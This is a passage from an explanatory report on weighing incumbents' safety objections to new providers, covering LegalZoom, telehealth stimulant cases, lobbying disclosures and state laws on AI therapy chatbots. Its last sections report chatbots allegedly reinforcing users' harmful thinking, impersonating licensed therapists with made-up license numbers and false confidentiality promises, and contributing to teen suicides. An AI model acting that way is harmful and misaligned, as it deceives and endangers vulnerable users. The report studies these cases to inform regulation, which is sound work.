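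The two sides settled later that year. Under the consent judgment in the North Carolina Business Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015), the software could stay on the market if a North Carolina lawyer reviewed each blank template and customers could see the template or the finished document before paying. The conditions would last two years, or until the legislature redefined the practice of law, whichever came first. The State Bar's president-elect, Mark Merritt, then backed a bill with similar protections, as the North Carolina Bar Association reported in *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*.

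None of these settlements tested the quality of the documents. The closest research is on human helpers, not software. *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) reviews almost a century of studies and concludes that specially trained nonlawyers can provide high-quality help. That weakens the claim that only a lawyer can do legal work safely. But a trained person can notice that a client is asking for the wrong document, and a fixed questionnaire may not. It is still largely unknown whether LegalZoom's customers did better or worse than they would have otherwise.

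### Stimulants from telehealth companies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the telehealth companies Done and Cerebral began prescribing Adderall and similar stimulants for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) after short remote visits. Federal law treats these drugs as having a high potential for abuse. By early May 2022, nurse practitioners at both companies had said they felt pressure to prescribe and that 30 minutes was too short to diagnose ADHD properly, according to Advisory Board (2022), which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting. A former Cerebral vice president had sued in April, alleging a plan to keep customers by prescribing stimulants to all ADHD patients, mHealthIntelligence reported in *CVS, Walmart to Reject Some Prescriptions From 2 Telehealth Startups*.

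Cerebral and Done both replied that they encouraged clinicians to use their own judgment. Some of the largest pharmacies had already begun delaying or blocking the two companies' prescriptions. In late May, Walmart and CVS said that after internal reviews they would stop filling either company's prescriptions for controlled drugs, according to Reuters' *Walmart, CVS to halt filling prescriptions for controlled substances by Cerebral, Done* (2022).

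Later evidence closely matched the warnings. Cerebral aimed to prescribe medication to 95% of patients in its medication plans after their first 30-minute visit, and had no medical basis for the figure, according to the Justice Department's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* (2024). It also planned to prescribe stimulants to all or nearly all ADHD patients without other conditions. The company left thousands of duplicate accounts unresolved, and at least one patient got stimulants from several of its clinicians after it had flagged that patient for misuse. Cerebral stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October 2022. Prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it forfeited about $3.65 million and kept to other terms.

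In November 2025, a jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. In July 2026, a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) summarizes the evidence in *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026). Done capped first visits at half the usual length and paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month for signing prescriptions every 30 seconds. Brody prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 patients he had never evaluated. Clinicians kept authorizing refills for patients in involuntary psychiatric holds and for some who had died. Three mothers testified that Done had ignored their attempts to warn it about their children.

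Most of these details come from prosecutors and investigators, who have reason to stress the harm, but a jury heard the evidence against Done, and Cerebral admitted to poor controls. The number of injured patients is less clear. In the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025), an Internal Revenue Service official said that Done's conduct led to addiction and in some cases overdose, but gave no figure. Some of the patients presumably had ADHD and needed the drug.

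Pharmacies and prosecutors did much to stop the practice, using powers they already had. Licensing didn't prevent it, since licensed clinicians were signing the prescriptions.

### What set the stimulant warnings apart

The four disputes differ in at least three ways that might help a regulator recognize a sound warning.

| Dispute | How specific was the warning? | Could the provider profit by overserving? | Who could notice an injury? |
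|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Named the drugs, the short visits and the pressure to prescribe | Yes, through monthly fees from patients who stayed on the drug | Families, clinicians and pharmacists, often quickly |
| Online eye tests | Named diseases and injuries from contact lenses | Somewhat, since the company also owned a contact lens shop | Often nobody until the disease had advanced |
| Nurse practitioners | Mostly general, about shorter training | Little sign of it in the veterans' hospitals | Researchers with very large samples |
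| LegalZoom | Mostly general, about unlicensed practice | Somewhat, by selling unneeded documents | Courts or heirs, perhaps years later |

Overserving looks like the most useful of the three, as long as the extra service is dangerous. An unneeded pair of contact lenses mostly wastes money, but an unneeded stimulant can cause addiction or psychosis. According to the DEA, Done's founder told employees that successful technology companies profit from addiction.

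Incumbents can also profit from providing unnecessary services. Optometrists who require an office visit get another chance to sell glasses. The AMA has also accused nonphysicians of ordering too many services, but the evidence is ambiguous. Chicago Policy Review points out that in one study the AMA cites, nurse practitioners and physician assistants ordered imaging more often than doctors by less than one percentage point.

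A specific warning is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily right. The optometrists named particular diseases and explained how a customer could miss them, but the evidence doesn't show that customers miss them more often where the test is legal.

When injuries are hard to see, a warning is harder to confirm but not much less likely to be true. If online eye tests were delaying glaucoma diagnoses, for example, regulators might hear no complaints for years.

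The people who warned about stimulants included the companies' own clinicians and a former executive, pharmacies that gave up sales by refusing prescriptions, and patients' mothers. None of them was mainly a competitor trying to keep customers. The case is therefore good evidence for listening to insiders, but weaker evidence about incumbents' objections, the kind a medical board or bar association is likely to make.

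### Whether four cases support a lesson

Four cases are too few to show that any of these features predicts a sound warning. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with whether warnings come true, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. The chance that it is present in the one confirmed case and absent from the other three is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

Anyone looking for a lesson will consider many features, though. With ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one fits the pattern by luck is

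1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

The pattern is also less clear than this, because the warning about nurse practitioners was partly right and nobody has properly tested the one about LegalZoom.

One more case can change the lesson. Chan and Chen cite two studies of early 20th-century midwives that found the first licensing laws meaningfully reduced deaths among mothers and infants. Those deaths were specific and visible, but overserving probably doesn't explain them, since a midwife can't do much to increase the number of births. A regulator who had concluded from the stimulant case that only overserving makes a new provider dangerous would have been wrong about midwives.

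Famous disputes are also not a random sample. Reporters wrote about Done because of the pills and the arrests, and the eye test case reached a state supreme court with help from the Institute for Justice, which chooses the cases it takes. A list of known disputes would probably omit a warning that led a company to quietly fix its product, or an objection that a regulator dismissed in a week. Bans also remove evidence, because a state that keeps a service out never learns how its own residents would have fared with it.

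Looking only at disputes with a known outcome biases the comparison toward harms that someone could see and prove, so warnings about slow or hidden injuries will tend to be missing or look unconfirmed.

These cases are more useful for suggesting questions than for predicting an answer. In the Utah dispute over automated prescription renewals, a regulator could ask whether anyone earns more when the software approves a refill, and whether clinicians inside the program share the medical board's concerns. Some of the harms the board named would be easier to notice than others. A severe drug interaction might put a patient in the hospital within days, but a patient who stays on an outdated drug for years may never complain, so a regulator would have to look for that harm in patients' records.

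## Read the lobbying records

Lobbying records help a regulator find out who is trying to influence a rule, which officials they have contacted and where they have put their position in writing. They are much less useful for deciding whether an AI product is dangerous. They are also incomplete, since a federal filing gives an organization's total lobbying spending but not how much went to AI, and the organization doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

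A reader usually has to combine several kinds of record. Federal filings are the easiest to search, but state registers, bill analyses and witness lists matter more for licensing, because states write most licensing laws. Public comments on proposed rules are often the best place to find the safety argument.

### What a federal filing contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organizations with their own lobbyists and firms that lobby for clients report to Congress every quarter, unless they spend or earn very little. The reports are due about 20 days after the quarter ends, and anyone can search them online. Each report gives a dollar total and has a separate page for each issue area, chosen from a fixed list of codes such as HCR for health issues. Each page lists the bills and topics, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists, along with certain government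 jobs they have held. For example, the AMA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists a lobbyist who had been a fellow in Senator Cory Booker's office.

The list of issue codes has none for AI, so filers report it under other codes. In the second quarter of 2026, the AMA put several of its AI topics under TEC, the code for telecommunications. Searching the text for "artificial intelligence," "AI" and related words will find much more than searching by code.

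A lobbying report gives one dollar total for all its issue pages. A lobbying firm estimates what the client paid it, and an organization with its own lobbyists estimates what it spent, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. Avenue Solutions (2026), an outside firm, reported $60,000 from the AMA for the first quarter of 2026. The report's two issue pages cover Medicare payment, pharmacists' services, health insurance tax credits, visas and student loans. The filing doesn't break down the $60,000 by issue, and AI isn't on either page.

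Adding up totals can go wrong in several ways:

- An organization's own total normally includes what it pays outside firms. Adding Avenue Solutions' $60,000 to the AMA's figure would count that money twice.
- Filers sometimes submit a report more than once. The AMA signed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 at 2:46 p.m. on April 20, and another *Lobbying Report* (2026) with matching health and Medicare pages seven minutes later.
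- Organizations may choose among three accounting methods. Two of them use definitions from the tax code, which take in some state and grassroots lobbying that the disclosure law leaves out, so two organizations' totals may not be comparable.

Much of the effort to influence policy never appears in these filings. The law's definition of lobbying mostly excludes advertising, lawsuits and research grants, as well as employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying.

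### How AI appears in the AMA's filings

The American Medical Association (AMA) spends heavily on federal lobbying. The AMA, the American Hospital Association and the main trade group for health insurers together reported spending $19.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Premium ACA Credits Top Health Lobbying Disclosures* (2026).

The share of the AMA's lobbying money that went to AI is unknown. Legis1, a commercial site that tracks lobbying, counted ten policy areas in the AMA's lobbying for the third quarter of 2025. Medicare and Medicaid payment was at the top, and AI was one of several topics further down.

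The issue pages are more informative than the total. The AMA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 has 14 of them. The health page alone has about 60 entries, and five mention AI. Across the whole report, the AI entries involve several different interests:

| Entry in the AMA's report | What physicians may gain or lose |
|---|---|
| "Digital health and the autonomous practice of medicine" | Software that works without a physician could take their patients |
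| "AI services/payment" | Medicare could pay for care that uses AI |
| "AI use in prior authorization" | Insurers could use AI to refuse payment for treatment a physician has ordered |
| "Prohibiting Physician Deep Fakes" | Fake videos could exploit a physician's name and reputation |

The AMA lists only the topics, so the right-hand column is an inference. Only the first entry, on autonomous practice, clearly describes a competitor. On payment, physicians may want more AI in medicine, and on prior authorization their opponents are insurers. Reporting that the AMA "lobbied on AI" therefore doesn't show that it lobbied against AI competitors. The first entry is much better evidence of that, and the same page shows that the AMA contacted both houses of Congress, the Department of Health and Human Services and the FDA.

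Even that entry doesn't give the AMA's position. The report also lists "H.R.1317 - I CAN Act, all provisions," a bill that would let nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses do more for Medicare and Medicaid patients. The AMA has campaigned against the bill, but a nurses' group that supported it could have filed the same entry.

The entries help a reader find the AMA's position. They list its comment letters to agencies, often with the number of the proposed rule, and agencies publish most such letters. One letter listed in the second-quarter report concerns proposed rule CMS-0062-P, on electronic standards and prior authorization for drugs. The letter will contain the AMA's argument and any evidence it cites.

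The timing of an entry also doesn't show what prompted it. In the AMA's report for the last quarter of 2025, the health page had an entry that read only "Artificial Intelligence." The report for the second quarter of 2026 has an entry on autonomous practice, and it covers the months in which Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription renewals. The AMA may have been reacting to Utah, or to one of the federal AI bills listed on the same page.

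### Bills the AMA opposed in the states

The AMA describes its positions much more plainly in its own accounts of its state work. Its *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that state legislatures defeated more than 150 bills that year that would have expanded what nonphysicians may do, and it describes all of them as threats to patient safety. The bills concerned nurse practitioners, nurse anesthetists, physician assistants, optometrists, pharmacists, psychologists, naturopaths and podiatrists. These are all human competitors, so the figure does not count AI disputes.

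The total is also hard to reproduce. The AMA gives separate figures for most of the professions, usually as minimums, including 33 defeated bills for nurse practitioners, 22 for physician assistants and at least 20 for nurse anesthetists. The separate figures add up to about 125 if we count one bill per state where the AMA gives only the number of states. In its review of the year's state advocacy, the AMA puts the number of defeated bills at more than 95. "More than 95" and "more than 150" can both be true, but anyone who wants to quote the larger number should ask the AMA for the list of bills.

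A bill the AMA opposed may have failed for other reasons. Most bills in most legislatures fail, many without a vote. Of at least 50 bills on nurse practitioners, the AMA counted 33 as defeated outright. Judging its influence would require knowing how often similar bills fail when physicians don't fight them.

Some of the bills have little to do with the safety of treatment. Arkansas considered letting nurse practitioners sign death certificates, and the AMA welcomed an amendment that allows this only when the hospital's medical staff permits it and no physician is immediately available. Accurate death certificates matter for public health statistics and sometimes for criminal investigations, but a mistake on one can't injure the patient. Other bills involve much more obvious dangers, such as those that would let optometrists operate on eyes.

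The AMA also pays for some of this work. Its Scope of Practice Partnership gave 19 grants in 2025 and has given $5 million since it began. The head of Indiana's medical association said a grant had helped the group "build the coalition, research and messaging" to defeat such bills. State associations spend this money on state disputes, so a reader who checks only federal filings could easily miss it.

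### State registers, bill analyses and witness lists

Most states keep a register of lobbyists and the organizations that employ them, but the quality varies, and an entry may be too broad to use. In Wisconsin, the Association of Health Plans lists a series of insurance topics and then "any other matters relating to health insurance and health care," which would cover almost any dispute about medical AI. The periodic reports are worth reading as well as the registration, because Wisconsin requires organizations to estimate how their lobbying time divides among the main bills and topics. Federal filers don't have to do this.

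Bill analyses are often better for finding out who took which side. In California, committee staff write an analysis before each hearing. It explains what the bill would change, summarizes the arguments and usually ends with a list of organizations for and against. Texas committees publish witness lists that show whom each person represented and whether they were for the bill, against it or neutral. These lists include people who registered a position but didn't speak.

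An organization may oppose a bill unless the author amends it, then drop its opposition by the next hearing if the author makes the changes. Someone who reads only the last analysis could conclude that nobody ever objected. It's better to read all the analyses in order alongside the amended versions, since the changes often show what each group wanted. An empty opposition list can also mean that the affected companies are small or didn't notice the bill.

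One example is California's AB 489, which became law in October 2025. State law already barred people without a health care license from using titles and phrases that imply they have one. AB 489 lets licensing boards enforce those bans against companies that develop or deploy AI products. It also bars advertising or features that imply that care or advice from AI comes from a licensed human. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

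The bill's sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, and the Service Employees International Union's state council, which represents many health workers. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps develop it. Members of both groups could lose work to AI, so their interest in the bill is easy to establish. But the harm is also easy to understand, because a patient who thinks a nurse is answering may follow advice that they would have checked if they had known it came from software.

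The text of AB 489 is better evidence of whether the bill is protectionist than its list of sponsors. The bill restricts how a company presents its product. It doesn't reserve any new task for license holders, and a company can keep offering an AI health service if it describes the service honestly. A sponsor that mainly wanted to keep AI out of health care would have had reason to ask for much more, such as a ban on AI advice without a physician. The law could still burden companies if boards read "imply" very broadly, so the boards' enforcement is worth watching.

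### How many lobbyists work on AI

The professions are a fairly small part of federal AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) wrote *Generative Influence* for Public Citizen, the consumer group that backed Utah's medical board. They searched House disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported working on at least one of these, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

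Many lobbyists work for several clients, so the analysis also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, and corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. Among corporate clients, software and services companies had 1,448 pairings, about 30%. Media and entertainment companies, a category that includes Google and Meta, had 9%, and financial companies had 8%. These percentages don't measure how many individual lobbyists each industry hired or how much it spent.

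The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Intuit with 51, and Amazon and Adobe with 48 each. The top 31 clients include no association of physicians or lawyers. The closest health incumbents are the drug makers' trade group, with 30, and the American Hospital Association, with 28. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also lobby, and spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

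These figures show who is present but measure effort only roughly. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The health page of the AMA's second-quarter report for 2026 lists 22 lobbyists and about 60 entries, five of them on AI. A similar search would probably count all 22 as AI lobbyists, even though some may have spent the quarter on maternity care or vaccines.

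The search also misses people. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying on data centers may write only "energy infrastructure." The industry labels are also debatable. The financial sector's 382 pairings include 42 from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. An AI lobbyist for a bank may be trying to restrict a competitor, to get permission to use AI, or both.

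Public Citizen wants stricter regulation of AI and opposes "deregulatory sandboxes." In its report, it blames the surge in lobbying for Congress's failure to regulate AI. The count doesn't establish that, since lobbying would also rise if companies expected new laws. But the disclosures are public and the method is simple, so a skeptic could repeat the count.

### Whether physicians' spending changes licensing laws

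*The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (2017), by the legal scholar Benjamin McMichael, compares political spending by physicians' and hospitals' groups with state laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. States where physicians' groups spent more were more likely to keep laws that restricted nurse practitioners and physician assistants, while more spending by hospitals' groups was associated with laws that gave the two professions more independence.

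One would expect this if each group were pursuing its own interests. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants compete with physicians, but hospitals employ them and can save money if no physician has to supervise them. The pattern also suggests looking for a well-funded group on the other side before assuming that the incumbents will get their way.

It is hard to tell how much lobbying spending affects licensing law. Physicians' groups may raise more money in states where they have long been influential, and those states might have kept their restrictions anyway, which would make spending look more powerful than it is. But physicians may also spend most when a legislature is about to loosen the law. High spending would then often come just before a defeat, making it look less powerful than it is. It's unclear which of these matters more. The money also buys influence on malpractice law,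 Medicaid rates and much else, so total spending is a poor measure of effort on licensing.

Some restrictions may protect patients even if lobbying spending keeps them in place. But McMichael's result is a reason for regulators to ask for evidence even when many states have the same rule, because incumbents may have lobbied for it in each one.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final rule. These comments are especially useful for judging a safety objection because the objector can cite evidence that others can look up.

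*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on AI regulation, submitted in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. The researchers removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and found it fairly accurate when they compared a sample of its work with citations they had marked by hand.

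Businesses cited less than every other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

In the study, trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses did and government documents about 2.3 times as often, but there was no clear difference in how often they cited research articles. An association that objects to an AI product may therefore submit a long, well-referenced comment that is mostly about the law. References to licensing statutes can show that the product is illegal today, but not that it injures anyone. The study has no separate category for professional bodies, so we can't tell from it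 whether medical or bar associations cite sources the way other trade groups do.

All kinds of organizations commonly cited their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included companies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, as an earlier study of public health comments had found, but they didn't find a reliable difference.

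A regulator can check this for a single objection by hand, marking which references concern harm from the product or a similar one, which concern only the law, and which the objector wrote or paid for. If no references concern harm, the objector has not yet supported the safety claim.

A high citation count doesn't show that a comment is good. A short comment citing one good trial would be worth more than a long one citing 50 news articles. Tran and colleagues didn't examine whether the cited sources support the commenters' arguments, or measure whether any comment changed a rule. They describe a separate study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment, so an agency that discusses an incumbent's comment at length may be rejecting it.

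### How much an interested party's objection proves

Once the records show that an objector has money at stake, a calculation helps readers decide how much to discount the objection. Every figure in this example is invented.

Suppose 30% of new AI products in some field are dangerous enough to justify a restriction. Incumbents lose business to a good product as well as a bad one, so they object to nearly everything: 95% of the dangerous products and 80% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The incumbents object to 285 of the dangerous ones and 560 of the safe ones, so the chance that a product they object to is dangerous is

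285 / (285 + 560) ≈ 34%.

That is barely higher than the 30% we started with. Now suppose that experts with nothing at stake object to 60% of the dangerous products and 15% of the safe ones. That is 180 dangerous products and 105 safe ones, so the chance becomes

180 / (180 + 105) ≈ 63%.

The experts miss more of the dangerous products than the incumbents do, but their objections are more informative because they seldom object to safe ones. The same figures also give the chance of danger when each group stays silent:

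| Who is judging the product | Chance it is dangerous if they object | Chance it is dangerous if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 34% | 10% |
| Disinterested experts | 63% | 17% |

An incumbent group's silence is more informative than its objection. If a group that fights almost every competitor doesn't oppose one, the product is probably fairly safe, or at least the group couldn't find anything wrong with it. The group might also have a commercial stake in the product, which is worth checking. Witness lists are useful for finding the bills and products that an incumbent chose not to oppose.

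In the example, an incumbent's objection slightly raises the estimated chance of danger and never lowers it. A legislator who learns that a medical association profits from a restriction should therefore mostly ignore the objection itself and look at whatever evidence the association supplied.

A group's real objection rates are unknown, but a regulator can use lobbying records to limit how far an objection should raise the estimated chance that a product is dangerous. After an objection, that chance can't exceed the starting chance divided by the share of all new products the group objects to. If the starting chance is 30% and the group objects to 90% of new products, its objection can't raise the chance above 30/90, or about 33%. A regulator could estimate that share from several years of witness lists and comment letters, by counting the relevant proposals the group opposed and those it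 left alone.

The AMA's 2025 record suggests that it very often opposes wider scope of practice for other professions. But the record lists only bills that the AMA chose to fight, so it can't show what share of such bills the AMA opposes. The AMA might also be more selective in opposing software than in opposing wider scope for nurses, since its members use AI themselves and may be paid for doing so.

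The experts' rates need checking too, because an expert who looks disinterested may not be. The AMA's grants helped pay for research and messaging in state disputes, and AI companies can fund studies as well. If an incumbent supplied an expert's data or paid for the work, the expert's objection is not fully independent of the incumbent's. The regulator should then put the chance of danger between 34% and 63%, probably closer to 34% if the expert did little more than repeat the incumbent's case.

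## Test the claimed harm against the evidence

An incumbent's objection is weak evidence by itself, so a regulator has to look at the evidence supporting it. The regulator should first ask the objector to make a claim specific enough to be proved false, because "This product is unsafe" is too vague to test.

AI therapy chatbots are a hard case because the psychologists, counselors and social workers who object to them could lose clients to the software, but they can also point to real deaths. Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the companies and testified before Congress.

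### State the harm so that it can be checked

A checkable claim specifies the users at risk, the injury, how often it happens, how the product causes it, and what observation would count against the claim. There are several kinds of chatbot, and each needs its own claim. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI, plays a character and keeps up a relationship with the user. A therapy bot is built to treat a condition. General assistants such as ChatGPT are neither, though many people confide in them.

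| Part of the claim | Companion chatbot | Purpose-built therapy bot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Teenagers who talk to it for hours a day | Adults with depression |
| Injury | Self-harm or a suicide attempt | Worse symptoms, or a crisis that nobody notices |
| Route | The bot agrees with harmful ideas to keep the user talking | The bot gives bad advice or fails to alert a person |
| Frequency | Attempts per 1,000 heavy users a year, against similar teenagers who don't use it | Mishandled crisis messages per 100, against therapists answering the same ones |
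| What would count against it | Equal rates among teenagers with similar earlier mental health | A trial in which users worsen no more often than patients in ordinary care |

Some claimed harms take a lot of work to test. State senator Steve Padilla's fact sheet for California's SB 903, a 2026 bill to restrict AI in psychotherapy, is quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It cites clinicians who worry that chatbots give incorrect treatment recommendations, make clients over-reliant and miss cues such as tone and eye contact. Researchers could test the first claim by giving the same cases to chatbots and therapists and counting the errors. To measure over-reliance, they would first need to define it, perhaps as putting off seeing a clinician. Missing eye contact is a limitation of the software that does not by itself show that clients are harmed, and therapists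 who work by text message have the same limitation.

Deaths are the most serious injury but the hardest to measure, because they are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 patients attempts suicide during a study, and a chatbot doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

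people in each group. Few trials of any psychological treatment come near that size. It would be unreasonable to demand that objectors prove a rise in deaths before a state acts, and a small trial without a death says very little about safety. Regulators will usually have to rely on more common warning signs, such as crisis messages that the bot mishandles.

### What the state laws forbid

Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Their laws differ a good deal, and Utah regulates the products without banning them.

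| State and year | What the law forbids | Room for a clinically tested product |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | No exemption |
| Nevada, 2025 | AI "specifically programmed" to give professional mental health care, and claims that AI can give it | No exemption |
| Utah, 2025 | Selling users' health information, or failing to disclose that the bot is AI | Allowed, with a legal defense for companies that file a safety policy |
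| Tennessee, 2026 | AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional | Allowed if it makes no such claim |
| Maine, 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional | Only with a licensed professional |
| Colorado, 2026 | Presenting AI as psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist | Supervised research, and some products reviewed by the FDA |
| Vermont, 2026 | Companies offering mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Approved research, and FDA-cleared products that a professional prescribes or recommends |
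| Rhode Island, 2026 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Only with a licensed professional |

The entries for Tennessee, Maine and Rhode Island follow the summaries in Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* also limits therapists. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record keeping, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

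The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets a fine of up to $15,000, and whom it covers depends heavily on the phrase "specifically programmed." The bill clearly covers a company that designs a bot to treat depression, but probably not one that sells a general assistant and never presents it as a source of therapy, even if users discuss their depression with it every night.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) names the injury it is meant to prevent, "psychological harm, including death by suicide." But its list of permitted providers includes nonlicensed psychotherapists on the state's roster, so the law distinguishes people from software more than it distinguishes trained providers from untrained ones.

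The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) exempts FDA-reviewed products only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so a bot that the FDA had cleared to treat depression wouldn't qualify.

Utah came closest to writing a testable claim into law. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a bot must disclose that it is AI before a new user starts, after a seven-day gap, and whenever a user asks. A company charged with unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law can defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy and followed it. The policy must describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the bot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. This comparison can be measured, although the company does the measuring.

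Companion chatbots mostly fall under different laws. Twelve states have passed them, and most take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws commonly require providers to tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors and have a protocol for users in crisis. A New York bill would go beyond therapy and cover chatbots that do the work of many licensed professions.

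### Who asked for the restrictions

*AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV), calls the state's law on AI therapy "A Profession-Led Victory." The chapter helped draft the bill, paid a lobbyist and organized testimony. It described AI therapy as a danger to the public and to "the integrity of licensed professionals." Its account doesn't give a number of injured clients or name a product that injured anyone.

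The sponsors of California's SB 903 were the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, an association of behavioral health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. All represent people or organizations whose work AI software could replace. But other incumbents, including the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association, opposed the bill unless its author amended it, as did the telehealth company Teladoc and the state Chamber of Commerce. Opponents argued that the bill would restrict AI tools that direct patients to the right care.

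The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Earlier that month he had signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

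The American Psychological Association (APA), the country's largest association of psychologists, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether chatbot companies were deceiving the public, according to Harrison Dupré's *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. In February 2025, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, told an FTC panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. He said the bots reinforce a user's thinking where a therapist would challenge it, The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reported. This is a good safety claim by the standard above because Evans identified who could be hurt, what the injury would be and how the bots could cause it, and a researcher can test whether a bot challenges a dangerous belief.

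The APA's testimony to a House subcommittee also included a claim about scope of practice, that AI should "augment, not replace" clinical judgment (Wright, 2025, *Examining Opportunities to Advance American Health Care*). Wright also said that AI could make health care more accessible, so the APA was not asking legislators to keep AI out of health care altogether.

Consumer groups made the most easily verified allegations. In June 2025 they sent the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) to the FTC and to the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state. They alleged that user-made therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio impersonated licensed therapists, gave made-up license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Anyone can check the license allegation by asking a bot for its number and looking it up. The National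 Union of Healthcare Workers, whose members have jobs to protect, joined the complaint.

Tech companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). A regulator should ask for the evidence behind a proposed exemption just as it would for a proposed ban.

### What the deaths of users show

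Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Evans cited her case to the FTC, along with that of a teenager called J.F. in court papers. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that when J.F. asked a chatbot about a conflict with his parents, it replied that his childhood had been "robbed" from him. McQue describes a Colorado girl, Juliana, who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

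In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can give a crisis line's number in one message and harmful information in another.

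These cases are strong evidence about how a chatbot could contribute to harm, because the transcripts record what the bot wrote. Most malpractice cases have no comparable record of a private conversation. The cases are much weaker evidence about how often such harm happens or whether the chatbot caused it, because people who are already suicidal also use chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

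A rough calculation shows why counting deaths can't settle the question. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and the product had no effect at all, the number of deaths among them would be about

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year.

A few lawsuits therefore can't show that the product raises the risk. But if it raised the risk by only 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody could see the increase in the total. The lawsuits may never establish cause either, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

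### How chatbots answer people in crisis

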